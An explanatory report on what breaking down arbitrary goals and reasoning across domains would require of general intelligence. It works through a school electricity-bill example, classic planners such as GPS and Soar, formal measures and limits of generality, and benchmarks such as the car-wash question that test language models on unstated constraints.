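# Breaking down any goal and reasoning across domains: what general intelligence would require, and what current AI systems do

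## What goal decomposition and cross-domain reasoning are

Goal decomposition means breaking a goal into a sequence of smaller goals until a person or machine can act on each one directly. Cross-domain reasoning means using knowledge or methods from more than one field. Both appear often in accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) includes creating subgoals in his definition of intelligence and requires an AGI to solve problems in different fields without new training for each. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) list long-term planning and using analogy in new situations among the abilities AGI would need.

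In this report, a *goal* is a condition on the world or on a piece of work that someone asks a system to bring about. A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition that the system pursues to help reach the goal. A *domain* is a field of tasks that share facts, methods and standards of success, such as chemistry, contract law or programming. Reasoning can cross domains by *transfer*, which means that learning in one domain improves performance in another, as when a student who knows calculus learns mechanics faster. It can also cross them by *combination*, when a single problem calls for several domains at once. Combination doesn't require transfer, because someone may learn about heating and contracts separately and still need both to solve one problem.

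A system can have either ability without the other. A chess program looks many moves ahead but can only play chess. Rathi considers even AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, narrow because it gained its skill by playing millions of games against itself, not by generalising from one field to another. A language model that only answered quiz questions about Roman law, enzymes and football would cover many domains without planning, because each task would be finished once it gave the answer.

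### A school's electricity bill

Suppose a head teacher asks for the school's electricity bill to fall by a fifth without colder classrooms. The school has electric heating and pays £50,000 a year: £40,000 for 200,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at 20p each, and £10,000 in other charges, some of which rise with the school's highest demand in any half hour. A fifth off the bill is £10,000. (The figures are invented, but the kinds of charge are ordinary ones.)

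Nobody can act on "cut the bill by £10,000" directly. A first attempt at splitting it might look like this:

| Subgoal | Domains | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out when and where the school uses electricity | Building physics | Nothing |
| 2. Use fewer units | | |
| 2a. Replace old lighting | Building physics | 1 |
| 2b. Heat rooms only for the hours in use | Building physics, timetables | 1, and a record of present room temperatures |
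| 3. Pay less for each unit | | |
| 3a. Read the supply contract | Contract terms | Nothing |
| 3b. Choose a tariff that fits the new pattern of use | Tariffs | 2 and 3a |
| 4. Lower the highest half hour of demand | Tariffs, building physics, timetables | 1 and 2b |
| 5. Check the bill and the temperatures | All of them | 2, 3 and 4 |

The right-hand column matters as much as the left. If the caretaker changes the heating before anyone has recorded the present temperatures, the school will not be able to show that its classrooms stayed as warm. If the business manager signs a new tariff first, she chooses it for a pattern of use that is about to change.

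Now the manager downloads the meter readings. She had expected lighting during lessons to be the main expense, but finds that 40% of the electricity, 80,000 kWh, is used while the building is empty. Fans, water heaters and radiators have been running all night. Halving that waste would save 40,000 kWh, or £8,000, so she takes new lighting off her list and puts a new subgoal at the top, finding out what runs at night and why.

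The rest requires combining knowledge from several domains. Rooms that cool overnight need reheating before the first lesson, and if every radiator starts at seven o'clock, the morning peak rises and so do the peak charges. The timetable shows the order in which rooms fill, so the caretaker can stagger the start and perhaps save the other £2,000. But the contract obliges the school to pay for at least 180,000 kWh a year. With consumption down to 160,000 kWh, the school would pay for 20,000 kWh it didn't use and lose half of the £8,000 saving. An energy engineer working alone would have reported the correct reduction in kilowatt-hours but overstated the saving in pounds. The plan therefore depends on renegotiating the contract, which had looked like a minor task.

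### The General Problem Solver

The idea of a machine that works by subgoals is nearly as old as AI research. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in logic. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and wrote GPS to reproduce what the students did. According to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) in *In Pursuit of Mind*, the recordings suggested that people choose a step by how much it helps them get from where they are to the goal.

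This method is called means-ends analysis. Newell and colleagues illustrated it with the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The school is some distance away, and a car can reduce that distance. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one. Overcoming each obstacle becomes a smaller goal. GPS did the same with *objects* (the things to change), *operators* (the permitted ways to change them) and a table that linked each kind of difference between objects to the operators that affect it.

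In one of their puzzles, GPS has to turn the expression "R, and if not P then Q" into "(Q or P), and R", using twelve rules of logic as its operators.

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds R at the wrong end. The table links differences of position to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". GPS applies the rule and gets "(if not P then Q), and R".
2. A new comparison turns up an "if–then" where the target has an "or". The first rule in the table for this difference accepts only expressions that already have an "or" in that place. Making the rule usable would mean removing the same difference that GPS is trying to remove, so it abandons that subgoal.
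3. The next rule turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". Here A is "not P", the two negations cancel, and the result is "(P or Q), and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them, and the expression matches the target.

The full trace uses 16 goals to make three changes to the expression. Step 2 is needed because, without some test of whether a subgoal is easier than its parent, the method could keep returning to the same goals.

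Newell and colleagues remarked that none of the chess or checkers programs of the time made essential use of subgoals. So a program can plan, in the sense of looking ahead, without breaking its goal into subgoals.

Decomposition helps partly because it reduces the number of sequences to search. If a solution takes twelve steps and each step offers ten choices, a blind search faces 10¹² sequences. Four subproblems of three steps each have only 4 × 10³, or 4,000, in total. Newell and colleagues made this argument for a planning method they added to GPS, in which the program strips detail from a problem, solves the simplified version and uses that solution as an outline for solving the original. They acknowledged that an outline may turn out to be "illusory". In their example, the first outline failed once GPS restored the detail, and a later one worked. The arithmetic also assumes that the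 problem is divided in the right places and that the parts don't interfere with one another. The minimum-purchase clause in the school's contract causes such interference.

GPS was "general" in that its problem-solving methods were separate from any subject matter. Given a different set of objects, operators and differences, it used the same methods to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in 33 goals. Newell and colleagues reported no case of transfer, in which practice at logic would have made GPS better at trigonometry.

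GPS also relied on people to decide what counted as an object, list the operators, name the differences and rank them by difficulty. Laird and Rosenbloom consider this a weakness, because knowing which actions and which aspects of a situation to include is a key insight in solving any problem. A programmer giving GPS the school's problem would have had to know to include the minimum-purchase clause in the description, which is much of the hard part. Newell and colleagues offered the nursery-school argument only as an illustration, and expressed "some hope" that GPS might manage such everyday thinking.

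### Soar and universal subgoaling

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) took the idea further in *Soar*, which described a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decision and learning on which any task is supposed to run. GPS had a short list of goal types, whereas Soar can create a subgoal for any decision that runs into difficulty, whether in choosing a step, carrying it out or evaluating the result. Laird and colleagues called this property universal subgoaling. They combined it with a stricter principle, automatic subgoaling, under which Soar creates a goal only when it reaches an *impasse*, where its stored rules fail to settle what to do next.

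Their running example is the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide about a three-by-three board with one gap. If three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them, there is a tie. Soar creates a subgoal to break the tie and evaluates the moves. Once it finds a preference that settles the choice, the subgoal ends and the move goes ahead. Soar then stores the result as a new rule, so that a similar position causes no impasse next time. Impasses can also arise within subgoals, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that this nesting can in theory continue indefinitely.

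The meter reading in the school example fits Soar better than GPS. The manager needs the reading because she doesn't know which saving to try first, but it doesn't itself bring the £50,000 bill any closer to £40,000. Much real decomposition involves subgoals like this, whose whole purpose is to find something out.

By 1986 Soar had run on many toy puzzles and on about a quarter of the functions of R1, a large industrial program that configured computers. Laird and colleagues listed abilities it still lacked, including planning deliberately, acquiring new tasks automatically, creating new representations and interacting with an outside environment. People still had to describe each task in Soar's terms. In *NL2GenSym*, language models do part of that job by writing Soar rules from ordinary text.

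### Language models and agents

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Tran and colleagues point out that this one operation is why such models can give an answer to any question. The big practical difference from GPS and Soar is that nobody writes a table of operators for the model, which takes requests in everyday language and draws on patterns from an enormous body of training text. This doesn't guarantee that the model will formulate the problem well.

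*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. For example, a model might attempt the same mathematics problem many times while a program checks its answers. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in the successful attempts. Developers use RL heavily to make *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. Tran and colleagues, who had little published detail to work from, thought it split a prompt into sub-problems and solved them in stages.

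An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, where it acts through tools, receives the results and acts again. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For the school, a harness might let the model open the meter file, search the contract and send messages to the caretaker. Without those tools the same model could only offer advice, so any test of an agent measures the model and the harness together.

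Larger jobs sometimes use an *orchestrator*, a model instance that splits a task, assigns the parts to other instances and combines their results. One instance could read the contract while another analysed the meter data, and the orchestrator would then have to detect that the minimum purchase in the first report cancels half the saving in the second. A *verifier* is an automatic check of whether a result is correct, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Only part of the school's problem can be checked this way. Code can confirm that the projected savings add up to £10,000, but whether the classrooms will be warm in January is beyond what any program can verify in June.

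### The stages of the work

The school's request involves seven kinds of work, and a system can be good at some and poor at others.

- **Interpret:** work out what the request requires, including any *unstated constraint*, a condition that the head teacher takes for granted and doesn't write down. The choir still needs a warm hall on Tuesday evenings.
- **Split:** replace the goal by subgoals, with their order and dependencies.
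- **Execute:** carry out the steps over weeks, keep track of what is done, and recover when something goes wrong.
- **Judge:** decide whether a step worked and whether the whole is good enough.
- **Transfer:** bring skill from one domain to another, as when someone who has traced waste in a factory's accounts looks for the same pattern in a meter file.
- **Combine:** use several domains on one question, as with the contract and the night-time heating.
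- **Learn:** pick up during the task what no earlier training supplied, such as this supplier's peculiar rules about notice.

These seven activities don't happen in a fixed order. The manager went back to splitting the goal after the meter reading, which was part of execution, and again after the contract clause. With GPS, the programmers interpreted the problem and supplied the domain knowledge, while the program split the problem, carried out the steps and judged the results. An agent given the head teacher's one sentence has to do all seven itself.

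## What "any goal" can mean in theory

The seven activities in the school example all serve one request, but a general intelligence is supposed to handle any request. Taken literally, this is impossible, because some goals contradict themselves, such as making a bill both a fifth lower and a fifth higher, and others break the laws of physics. "Any goal" therefore has to mean something weaker, and there are several possible meanings.

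### Universal intelligence

One option is to take an average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
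- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and for its next *reward*, a number that is higher when things are going well.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
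- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The goal is implicit in the reward. Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that an agent understands language, so the agent has to discover the goal from what earns a reward, as an animal does in training. They acknowledge that this mixes the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to do it.

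The factor 2^(−K) is there because E is infinite and its members can't all count equally. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

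A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a much larger one by sliding down. These two come from Legg and Hutter, and the third is chess. The complexities and scores below are invented.

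| Environment | K in bits | Weight | V for a simple learner | V for a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slide | 6 | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4096 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.8/16 + 0.5/64, or about 0.058. The chess program scores 1/4096, or about 0.00024, so the learner's score is about 237 times higher even though it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

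That ordering depends on the weights. If the reference computer had the rules of chess built in and could describe the game in 3 bits, chess would have a weight of 1/8 and the chess program would rank higher. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

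The weights also fit badly with the goals people set. A description of the school, with its building, timetable and supply contract, would surely take more than 1,000 bits, so its weight would be below 10⁻³⁰⁰. An agent could fail there completely without any visible effect on its score. A high Υ would be evidence of how well an agent would do at the school only if agents that learn well in simple environments also learn well in complicated ones, which is an empirical question.

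No one can calculate Υ either, because no program computes K for every input. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter had named AIXI, is also uncomputable. AIXI maximises a weighted average, so it need not succeed in every environment. On this reading, an ability "over all goals" is coherent only as a matter of degree, and only once someone has chosen the weights.

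### Goal-completeness and efficiency

*Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an all-or-nothing property instead. A computer is *Turing-complete* if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. The post calls an AI *goal-complete* if it can take any goal as input and act in ways that effectively steer the future towards that goal. It predicts that AI will develop as computer hardware did. In 1976 the arcade game Breakout had its own purpose-built circuits, whereas manufacturers now put a general-purpose chip in nearly everything, including microwave ovens, and write a separate program for each product. Similarly, one general AI system would take each goal as its input.

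The comparison is useful for forecasting how developers might build things, but it doesn't hold mathematically. Turing proved that a single machine can imitate every other, but no such result is possible for goals. Suppose a deterministic program must press one of two buttons wired to a box. The box runs a copy of the program on the same inputs and gives a reward only when the program presses the button that the copy doesn't. The program never gets the reward, though a different program could get it every time. So every deterministic program fails at some achievable goal. (A program that tossed a coin would get the reward half the time.) Nobody is likely to build such a box, but the possibility of one refutes the literal claim.

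A commenter on the post found another gap. A program that acts at random until it reaches the goal would also count, if it had unlimited time and no mistake were irreversible. The post's author agreed that very slow or very weak steering is a degenerate case. Defending the claim that humans are goal-complete, the author then said that many people in the smartest quartile can produce plans that should do much better than random on a very broad range of goals. I think this weaker claim, about a level of success on a range of goals, is more defensible than a claim about every goal.

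Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had addressed the problem of slow steering in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). He distinguished intelligence from *optimisation power*, which depends on how small a share of the possible outcomes is as good as the one achieved. Opening a lock with 1,024 combinations takes 10 bits of optimisation power, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who tries the combinations one after another and someone who works out the number from a clue both achieve those 10 bits. To compare their intelligence, Yudkowsky would divide by the resources each used, or by the amount of design work that had already gone into the system. (François Chollet's later definition of intelligence makes a similar allowance for prior knowledge and experience.)

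This ratio penalises blind trial and error but has no term for breadth, so someone still has to list the domains for the "cross-domain" part. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, argued that something is a resource only if it could have served another goal. The caretaker's hours count as a resource in the school's energy plan because the school also needs him to mend the roof. The amount of resources a plan uses therefore depends on what else the people who set the goal care about.

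### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that seems to make generality impossible. It applies to methods that search a finite set of options, where each option has one of a finite set of scores and a method can learn an option's score only by trying it. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to options, with each assignment equally likely, all methods that never try an option twice, including blind search, do equally well after the same number of tries.

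If each of three options scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Suppose a method can try two options and succeeds if it finds a 1. Whichever two it tries, both score 0 in two of the eight assignments, so it succeeds in the other six. Using the first score to choose the second option makes no difference, because the first score carries no information about the others.

Now suppose that options 1 and 2 always have the same score, which leaves four assignments. A method that tries options 1 and 3 finds a 1 in three of the four. A method that tries options 1 and 2 finds a 1 in only two, because its second try always repeats the first score. The first method is better because of this regularity, and it would be worse if options 1 and 3 were the matching pair instead.

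A commenter on the goal-completeness post used the theorem to argue that a random action generator is as good as a superintelligence, averaged over all goals. The commenter's reasoning was that most goals specify a place for every atom in the universe. Humans and random actors would both fail at nearly all of those goals, so an average over them would hide any difference between the two.

But the argument goes further than the theorem allows. In Wolpert and Macready's setting the scores are hidden, whereas an agent has usually been told its goal. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off. An agent that knows the wiring will succeed whether the goal is "on" or "off", while one that presses a button at random will succeed half the time. The informed agent therefore does better on average across every possible goal for the lamp. The two agents would do equally well on average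 only if the wiring were also random, so that knowledge of one world was useless in the next.

The usual reply is that goals and environments in the real world have structure. Commenters on the post made this point, and the post's author added that "most" programs would print enormous, nearly random tapes that no computer on earth could produce, yet nobody counts this against Turing-completeness. I find the reply convincing, but the theorem still limits any claim to generality, because a system can do better than chance only if it relies on assumptions that fit its world, whether engineers wrote them in or the system learned them. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one such assumption.

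### How hard planning can be

A plan may be very hard to find even with a perfect description of the world. Much of the theory concerns *STRIPS*, a notation from the early 1970s that describes a situation as a list of yes-or-no facts. Each action is defined by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts it makes true or false, much like the operators in GPS. At the school, the action "change the heating" might require the fact "temperatures recorded" to be true.

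Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows reasonably slowly (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computer scientists expect that no method can solve all these problems quickly, but nobody has proved it.

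Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion situations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Because the number is finite, a program that explored every situation would be guaranteed to find the right answer eventually, but nobody could use this method on large problems. Sometimes the plan itself is too long to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. With 64 discs and one move a second, that would take about 585 billion years.

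*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning is closer to what people usually mean by breaking a goal into steps. The planner starts with a task and a library of recipes. Each recipe replaces a task with smaller ones and constrains their order, and the process continues until only direct actions are left. In *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved that the unrestricted version is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always determine correctly whether a plan exists. This is because recipes can call themselves and the steps of different tasks can interleave. A program that tries longer and longer decompositions will find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. Forbidding recipes from calling themselves removes the problem but sacrifices some flexibility.

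These results rule out a method that is guaranteed to work for every goal. No such method exists for HTN planning, and almost certainly no fast one exists for STRIPS. These limits apply to human planners as much as to machines, so they can't be a reason to think that people have general intelligence and computers don't.

The results also concern the worst case, and they don't measure how often people run into it. The school's plan has fewer than ten steps. Its subgoals affect one another, which makes planning harder, but nothing in it resembles 64 discs. The head teacher can also accept a decent plan without proof that it is the best, or give up a goal that turns out to be too difficult. A system could therefore succeed at most of the goals people set without violating either theorem, but whether one does has to be tested by experiment.

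### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what a system must have learned if it succeeds at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A *world model* is an approximation of those probabilities.

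A basic goal in this setting is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such subgoals in a fixed order has *depth* n. Goals can also offer alternatives: a maintenance robot might have to carry out a repair in several steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues call it *bounded* if, for every goal of depth n or less,

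chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds.

Here δ (delta) limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would manage the repair or the report 50% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.2 has to manage at least 40%. An agent can fail at impossible goals and still meet the definition, since the best possible agent fails at those too.

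The theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can reconstruct the environment's probabilities. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error of the reconstruction is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or comes closer to the best possible performance.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a heater keeps tripping, and pressing its reset button restarts it with probability 0.35. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: light a red lamp and then get at most k restarts in 20 presses, or light a green lamp and then get more than k. The agent can't change the odds of a restart, so it should choose the more likely alternative.

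| k | Chance of at most k restarts | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Green |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Green |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Red |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Red |

A perfect agent switches lamps at k = 7, so the observer's estimate is 7/20, or 0.35. The exact match with the true value is luck, because with 20 presses the estimate moves in steps of 0.05. An agent with δ = 0.5 could choose either lamp at 6 and at 7, where the worse choice is still more than half as good as the better one, but not at 5 or 8. Its switch would therefore give an estimate between 0.30 and 0.40.

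The general guarantee is looser than that. Each press adds two subgoals and the lamp adds one, so 20 presses make a goal of depth 41. At that depth, the formula bounds the error at 0.11 for the perfect agent and 0.15 for the other. With 2,000 presses, the perfect agent's bound falls to 0.011.

The argument depends on deep goals, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Even with deep goals, the permitted error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If the heater restarted only once in a hundred presses, the permitted error after 20 presses would be 0.022, which is more than the probability itself, 0.01.

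Real agents don't satisfy a bound on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on recorded random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals. The reconstruction still worked as long as the agents did well on average, and its average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

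The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the lamps by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible chance, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Even when δ is below one half, randomness makes the result less precise. With the same figures of 0.35 and 20 presses, and δ = 0.2, a deterministic agent's switching point is fixed exactly, but Cifuentes finds that a randomising agent's could fall in any of three places.

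Other assumptions remain. The probabilities must stay the same over time, which they don't when an electricity supplier changes its prices. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. The agent also faces no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes warns that adding one might make the extended theorem false.

The result is also narrower than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. The theorem covers many goals, but only in one environment. The researchers argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to the environment, because it must then know what causes what. So even a perfect score on every goal in one domain wouldn't show that a system could work in another.

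### A class of goals, a success rate and a budget

The definition of a bounded agent comes close to a testable reading of "any goal" because it specifies a class of goals and a success rate. But it sets no limit on time or other resources, so "eventually" could mean in a thousand years. With such limits added, the claim would be that the system succeeds at a stated rate, within stated limits, on goals that somebody else picks from a stated class.

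For the school, the class might be "cut a school's yearly electricity bill by 10 to 20% without making rooms colder, given the meter readings, the supply contract and a caretaker who answers messages". The rate might be four schools in five. The budget might be £500 of computing and 20 hours of staff time within one term.

"Arbitrary" is still meaningful here if the developers finish the system before anyone picks the goals and don't know which ones will come up. The claim has to include how the goals are picked, because the success rate depends on it. A system that always succeeds on easy goals and never on hard ones will score 90% if nine goals in ten are easy.

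The budget should include the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but this helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and checking ten energy plans also takes time. The success rate needs a point of comparison too. Richens and colleagues compare their agents with the best possible agent, but nobody can calculate how well that agent would do for a school. The practical substitute is the success rate a competent energy consultant would achieve with the same information and budget.

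Claims of this kind can be falsified, unlike "it can achieve any goal", but they don't always show which of two systems is more general. A system that handles a wider class of goals than another at the same success rate and cost is more general. If it fails more often, the comparison depends on how much each goal matters, and someone has to choose weights, as Legg and Hutter did with 2^(−K).

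## Working out what a request requires

Somebody has to turn the head teacher's one-sentence request for a lower electricity bill into a *specification* before anyone can split it into subgoals. A specification describes what would count as success and what the work must not change, and most of that information is missing from the request.

| Condition | How a system could learn it |
|---|---|
| The bill falls by a fifth and classrooms stay as warm | The request states it |
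| The kitchen freezers stay on | General knowledge |
| The hall is warm for the choir on Tuesday evenings | The bookings calendar |
| The school pays for at least 180,000 kWh a year | The supply contract |
| A three-year contract would be acceptable | Asking the head teacher |
| The system may recommend a contract but not sign one | Written permissions, or asking |

A mistake at this stage affects every later step. Suppose an agent reads the request as "use a fifth fewer units". It could split that goal sensibly and carry out each step, but the bill would fall by only 8% because of the minimum purchase. Checking the subgoals wouldn't reveal the error, since all of them would have succeeded.

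### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk. The unstated constraint is that the car has to be at the car wash.

Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported how the models answered when they had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 wrongly chose "walk". Over ten runs each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Some people also got it wrong. Of the 10,000 who answered the question, 71.5% correctly chose driving.

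Some of the correct answers were given for reasons that had little to do with the car. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. In ten further runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the right reasoning when it said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still chose walking.

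Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, has since polled mixtures of older and newer models. In its poll *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, 28 of 44 votes were for walking. In *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Changing the distance reversed the majority, although distance has no bearing on the right answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this influence in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They didn't let the models write an answer. They fixed the point at which the answer would appear and read off a decision score:

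s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means that the model gives both words the same probability. At +2.2, walking is about nine times as likely as driving, and at +13.8 it is about a million times as likely. Those were the lowest and highest averages among the six models in the first version of the paper, so all six preferred walking. A seventh model in the revised version, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question. (In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write its answer, the same model was right once in ten runs.)

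Li and colleagues then replaced one phrase at a time and recorded how far the score moved. Changing "just 100m away from my home" to "100km away from my home" moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as far as changing "get my car washed" to "buy a coffee". The first version of the paper emphasised this ratio. But 100 kilometres is an extreme distance, and with vaguer replacements for both phrases, the ratio for the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 19. Li and colleagues now use the ratio only to rank the influence of the two phrases, which seems right.

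In their other experiment, which is more informative, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked about both a car wash and a coffee shop. Distance should affect the answer for the coffee shop but not for the car wash. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
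| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

So the goal does have an effect, because every model switches to driving sooner for the car wash. But it acts as one more weight on the scale, when it ought to settle the matter. Even GPT-OSS-120B leans further towards driving as the distance grows, and it gets the question right because its switching point happens to lie below the distances people ask about. (The "never" for GPT-OSS-20B, which would apparently walk 100 kilometres for coffee, is a warning that these scores may differ from the advice a model would write out.)

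### Right answers that don't depend on the constraint

A model that always recommended driving would pass the car-wash test without any reasoning about cars. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two versions of a question differ in one fact, which reverses the action people prefer. For the car wash, the second version might add that the car is already parked there. They scored ten models, as they stood in July 2026, by *selectivity*:

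S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the constraint is removed. A model that always answers "drive" has p(A) = 1 and p(R) = 1, so its selectivity is zero.

The models made both kinds of error. When the constraint was removed, they still chose the demanding action in 19 to 28% of cases, depending on the type of constraint. When it was in place, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time for most types, but only 73% of the time when an object had to be present somewhere. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said to drive 46% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave the right answer 47% of the time on questions of this type.

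Telling a model to break down the goal first does not reliably fix this. Li and colleagues tested that instruction on four models, along with one to list the necessary conditions and one to think step by step. Only one of the twelve combinations produced an improvement that survived statistical correction, which was a 0.04 rise in selectivity when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Six combinations lowered selectivity. A model breaks down the request as it already understands it, so it may just list the steps for walking to the car wash.

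Other researchers report larger gains from prompting, but a model can pass their tests more easily by being cautious. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that a short instruction to check feasibility helped both models they tried it on. But all 1,145 tasks were impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task impossible would also have improved. Prompts can also lose their effect when they are part of a longer prompt, as they usually are in agents. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reported that a reasoning template greatly improved answers to the car-wash question, but in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the template's accuracy fell from 100% in a ten-line prompt to between 0 and 30% in a 60-line prompt from a working product.

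### Looking for constraints and asking about them

General knowledge is enough for the car wash, but not for the choir or the supply contract. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests agents that build systems to order, and its results include much newer models. At the first level, the agent gets the problem and its constraints. At the second, the agent still gets a correct statement of the problem but has to find the constraints. Every model below scored lower at the second level than at the first.

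| Model | Constraints given | Constraints to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The leading models did not do much worse when the customer described only a symptom or asked for the wrong solution. The researchers had expected agents to do worst in these cases, because they would build the wrong system. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.54 and 0.55 at these two harder levels, not far below its 0.62. Most of the drop in score came at an earlier level, where the agent knew what the problem was but had to discover the conditions around it. In the school example, an agent would therefore be more likely to overlook the minimum purchase than to mistake the purpose of the request.

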